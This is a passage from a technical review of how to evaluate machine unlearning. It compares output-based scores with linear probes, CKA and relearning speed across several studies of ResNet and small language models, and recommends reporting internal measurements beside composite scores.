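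Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, use a construction of this kind to prove that a model can match a retrained model's outputs perfectly without having the same features. A ResNet-18 allows many such differences because its last layer reduces 512 features to ten scores on CIFAR-10. The proof shows only that such models can exist, so experiments are needed to find out whether unlearning methods produce them.

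### Probes, CKA and relearning speed

A **linear probe** tests whether a model's features still separate the forgotten class from the others. The evaluator freezes the network up to its last hidden layer and trains a new final layer on the full training set, including the forget set. If the new layer classifies examples of the forgotten class correctly, the features contain enough information to identify it.

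**Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** measures whether two models arrange the same images in the same way. Let X and Y hold the two models' features, with one row per image and each column shifted to average zero. Then:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

Each entry of XXᵀ measures how similar the first model's representations of two images are, and YYᵀ does the same for the second model. The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1.

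Suppose one model gives two cats a feature value of +1 and two dogs −1, while another gives the cats −1 and the dogs +1. Their CKA is 1 because both models group the animals by species. A third model that groups each cat with a dog has a CKA of 0 with either of the first two. Because CKA doesn't depend on how a model encodes a grouping, it is suitable for comparing separately trained networks.

**Relearning speed** is how quickly a model regains its performance when it trains on forgotten material again. The baseline is the reference model's speed, as in OpenUnlearning's robustness test.

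### A new last layer

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, removed each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn from a ResNet-18 and then trained linear probes. These are some of their average accuracies on test images of the removed class:

| Model | Ordinary output | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 94% |
| Retrained | 0% | 77% |
| SalUn | 0% | 93% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92% |
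| UNSIR | 0.5% | 85% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 75% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 67% |

By output accuracy, all five methods match the retrained model almost exactly. The probe results differ by up to 26 points.

In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class cluster around their average, and the last layer's weights for that class point towards that average. Gao and colleagues found that unlearning turned the forgotten class's weights away from its average, while the features of its images largely stayed in their cluster. To test this explanation, they let each method change only the last layer. The random-label method still reduced forget accuracy to 0%, and accuracy on the retained classes was 93.4%, compared with 92.9% when it could change the whole network. This version has exactly the same features as the original model, so a probe would recover the forgotten class as well as it did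 before unlearning.

The retrained model reaches 77% probe accuracy without having seen the removed class, because features learned from nine kinds of object also help to distinguish a tenth. High probe accuracy is therefore evidence of failed unlearning only if it exceeds the retrained model's. On CIFAR-10, SalUn and random labels exceed the retrained model's accuracy by about 15 points, SCRUB is close to it, and gradient difference is ten points below it. When the experimenters removed single classes from CIFAR-100, the retrained model's probe accuracy was 85%, higher than the original model's 75%, and every unlearning method scored below the retrained model. That test covered only five classes, and the results differed widely between them.

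Gao and colleagues nevertheless count lower probe accuracy as better, even when it falls below the retrained model's. As a remedy, they set the last layer's weights to the class averages, so that a method cannot succeed just by turning those weights away from the averages. With UNSIR, this lowered probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31%, 46 points below the reference. With random labels, the model still recognised 81% of the removed class in ordinary use. The first model forgets too much and the second hardly forgets, but both count as improvements if lower probe accuracy is always better.

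### H-LR on a thousand classes

*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) tested whether the problem persists at a larger scale. The main experiment removed 100 random classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. It compared nine unlearning methods with a retrained model that took almost 78 hours to train.

All nine unlearned models had a higher CKA with the original model than with the retrained one. Khan and colleagues' activation distances also placed unlearned vision-language models closer to the original. Some similarity to the original is inevitable because unlearning starts from it, and the original and retrained models have a CKA of about 0.88 with each other because they share 900 classes. But several of the nine methods produced nearly the same features when they changed only the last layer, and their output scores fell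 only a little.

Kim and colleagues combine outputs and features in a score called H-LR. Its output part, AGL, extends the tug-of-war score to four sets: the training and test images of both the forgotten and the retained classes. The feature part, AGR, is

AGR = (1 − G) · C

where C is the CKA with the retrained model. G is the gap between the two models' accuracies when a simple classifier labels each image by a vote among the five images with the most similar features. Both C and G are averages over three other image collections, one of them consisting of birds. Finally:

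H-LR = 2 / (1/AGL + 1/AGR)

This is the harmonic mean of the two parts, and 1 is a perfect match. The paper gives no scores for the original model, but the accuracies and similarities it reports are enough to calculate them:

| Model | AGL | AGR | H-LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (do nothing) | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| DUCK | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
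| SCRUB | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| SalUn | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

DUCK moves the features of each forgotten image towards the nearest wrong class. Pseudo-labelling trains the model to give each forgotten image the most likely label among the retained classes.

The first row shows that doing nothing already gives an AGR of 0.81, so DUCK has closed only about a fifth of the distance to a perfect match, and SCRUB has moved further from the reference. Pseudo-labelling barely altered the features. Its nearest-neighbour accuracy was within 0.1 points of the original model's on all three collections. Its high H-LR therefore comes from correct outputs and undamaged features, with little sign that the features moved towards the retrained model's.

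H-LR also gives the same score, 0.09, to two models that fail in opposite ways: the original model, which has forgotten nothing, and the SalUn model, which gets only 20% of the retain set right.

Removing random classes makes the test easier than it could be, because a model can often learn similar features from the remaining classes. Kim and colleagues therefore also removed the ImageNet classes most similar to those in one of the other collections, such as the birds. This widened the difference between the original and retrained models. As the number of removed classes rose from 100 to 300, DUCK and pseudo-labelling kept their high AGL but their AGR fell, because their outputs stayed close to the retrained model's while their features stayed close to the original's.

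### Different errors on forgotten and retained images

Retrained models differ internally as well as in accuracy, so a CKA of 1 is not a realistic target. Yong and colleagues measured this variation by retraining a ResNet-18 ten times on CIFAR-10 without the aeroplane images. Pairs of retrained models typically had a CKA between 0.78 and 0.84 on the aeroplanes and between 0.91 and 0.94 on the retained images.

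They also measured the direction in which each method moved the features. For a set of images, they subtracted the original model's average features from the unlearned model's, did the same for a retrained model, and calculated the cosine between the two shifts. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and −1 means the opposite one. The four unlearned models below all have 0% forget accuracy and at least 97% retain accuracy:

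| Model | CKA, forget | CKA, retain | Direction, forget | Direction, retain | Probe, forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 0.92 | – | – | 98% |
| Retrained | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 45% |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.93 | −0.28 | 46% |
| SSD | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.34 | 70% |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 75% |
| POUR-P | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 83% |

SSD stands for selective synaptic dampening, Amnesiac is a method from 2021, and POUR-P uses a projection to change only the features of the last hidden layer.

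SCRUB moved the internal representation of the average aeroplane image in nearly the same direction as retraining, and almost exactly as far. It moved that of the average retained image 4.6 times as far as retraining, in a partly opposite direction. The original model's CKA on the retained images falls within the range for retrained models, so leaving the model unchanged would have matched retraining better on those images. SCRUB's retain accuracy was 99%, so that metric did not detect the mismatch.

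Some of the lower agreement in direction on retained images, which Yong and colleagues emphasise, is normal. An additional retrained model had an agreement of only 0.54 with the other ten, presumably because removing the aeroplanes hardly moves the other classes and chance determines much of the direction. The difference between POUR-P's two cosines is about the same as for that retrained model. The negative values for SCRUB and SSD are well outside the range that retraining produced.

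All seven methods in the study fell outside the retrained models' range on CKA for the aeroplanes. That range may be too narrow because the CIFAR-10 models started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100. Models that start from independent random weights could differ more from one another.

The probe and CKA also rank different methods first. SCRUB almost matches the retrained model on the probe but has a lower CKA on the aeroplanes than the original model. POUR-P has the highest CKA of the four but the worst probe result. CKA on the forget set compares how each model arranges aeroplanes relative to one another, while the probe tests whether aeroplanes stand apart from other classes, so a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

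Probe results are also hard to compare across studies. The retrained model's probe accuracy was 45% here and 77% in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which used the same dataset and type of network. The choice of class probably explains little of this gap, because the standard deviation across their ten classes was under five points. Differences in the starting weights or in how the probe was trained are more likely causes. An evaluator therefore has to train and probe the reference in exactly the same way as the unlearned model.

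### What relearning adds

Features can differ without practical effect, so Yong and colleagues also trained the models on five aeroplane images and counted how many passes through them it took to reach 90% accuracy on unseen aeroplanes. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90%, after 44 to 48 passes. SSD models took 25 to 35 passes and kept much more of their accuracy on the other classes.

SCRUB models recovered within five passes but lost all accuracy on the retained classes. Amnesiac models never recovered, although their features were the farthest from the reference and a probe could still identify 75% of the aeroplanes. There were only three runs per method, but distance from the reference does not predict relearning speed by itself, and it can reflect damage as well as leftover knowledge.

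Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) provide cleaner evidence in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* because they made the outputs match first. They took small language models that had learned both wanted and unwanted material, such as English and Korean, and trained them to imitate a reference model that had learned only the wanted part. The imitators' outputs matched the reference's almost perfectly on both kinds of material. The researchers then trained both on the unwanted material, and the imitators learned it much faster than the reference did.

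A model with random starting weights, trained to imitate the same outputs, learned the unwanted material about as slowly as the reference. The two imitators differed in their starting weights, so the other one must have learned faster because of what its weights already held. Any composite built from outputs would still give the two nearly the same score. This is the strongest evidence here that a model can match a reference's outputs while retaining the forget set's influence.

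*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) turns relearning speed into a score. Relearning convergence delay adds up a model's remaining error on the forget set at each step of relearning, so slow recovery gives a high value. Tran and Woo report it beside the average gap, but they try to maximize it instead of matching the retrained model's delay. A model that has over-forgotten starts with a larger error and can score higher for that reason alone. SalUn, for example, had a high delay but a poor average gap. The difference between a model's delay and the retrained model's would be a better measure.

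### Inside the composite or beside it

Sometimes only the outputs matter. If a company lets users send questions to a model but keeps its weights private, users cannot train a probe or inspect the features, so they can exploit only the outputs. A developer correcting wrong labels may also care only about the answers. Yong and colleagues accept this for outsiders who see only outputs, but note that many developers release their weights and that an auditor may have access to them. The (ε, δ) definition of unlearning covers the models themselves, so a model that matches the reference only in output does not satisfy it.

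Even when a model's internals matter, adding an internal measurement to the composite score creates new problems. The result would depend heavily on which measurement the evaluator chose, since SCRUB does better on the probe and POUR-P does better on CKA. The composite would also combine an output target that the original model misses badly with a similarity measure on which the original model already scores above 0.8.

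*AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the tug-of-war score and internal measurements separately, which reveals a trade-off that a combined score would hide. Its method estimates the part of each layer's weights that supports one class and subtracts an adjustable multiple of it. On CIFAR-10, the multiple that gave the best tug-of-war score raised it from 0.93 to 0.98, a closer match to the retrained model in output. But that multiple matched the retrained model less closely than the default did on NMI, one of the paper's measures of the structure that the forgotten class keeps in the features. The retrained model scored 0.41, the default multiple 0.38 and the multiple with the best tug-of-war score 0.61.

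Their CKA results also show that an unlearned model can end up closer to the retrained model than to the original. Their method did this when the multiple was chosen by search, and it came closer to the retrained model than any other method they tested.

Evaluators should therefore report internal measurements beside the composite score, as separate differences from the retrained model, along with the original model's values and the spread among several retrained models. These measurements take little extra work once the retrained model exists. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, the feature measurements took 38 seconds and the output accuracies almost 17 minutes. A developer who plans to release the weights should reject any method whose model recovers much faster than the retrained model, whatever its composite score.

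All three studies of features removed whole classes of images. Kim and colleagues warn that removing a single example is unlikely to shift CKA noticeably, so checking the deletion of a few people's photographs still requires tests tailored to those photographs. For facts in language models, researchers can use the Unlearning Depth Score to examine the activations one answer at a time.
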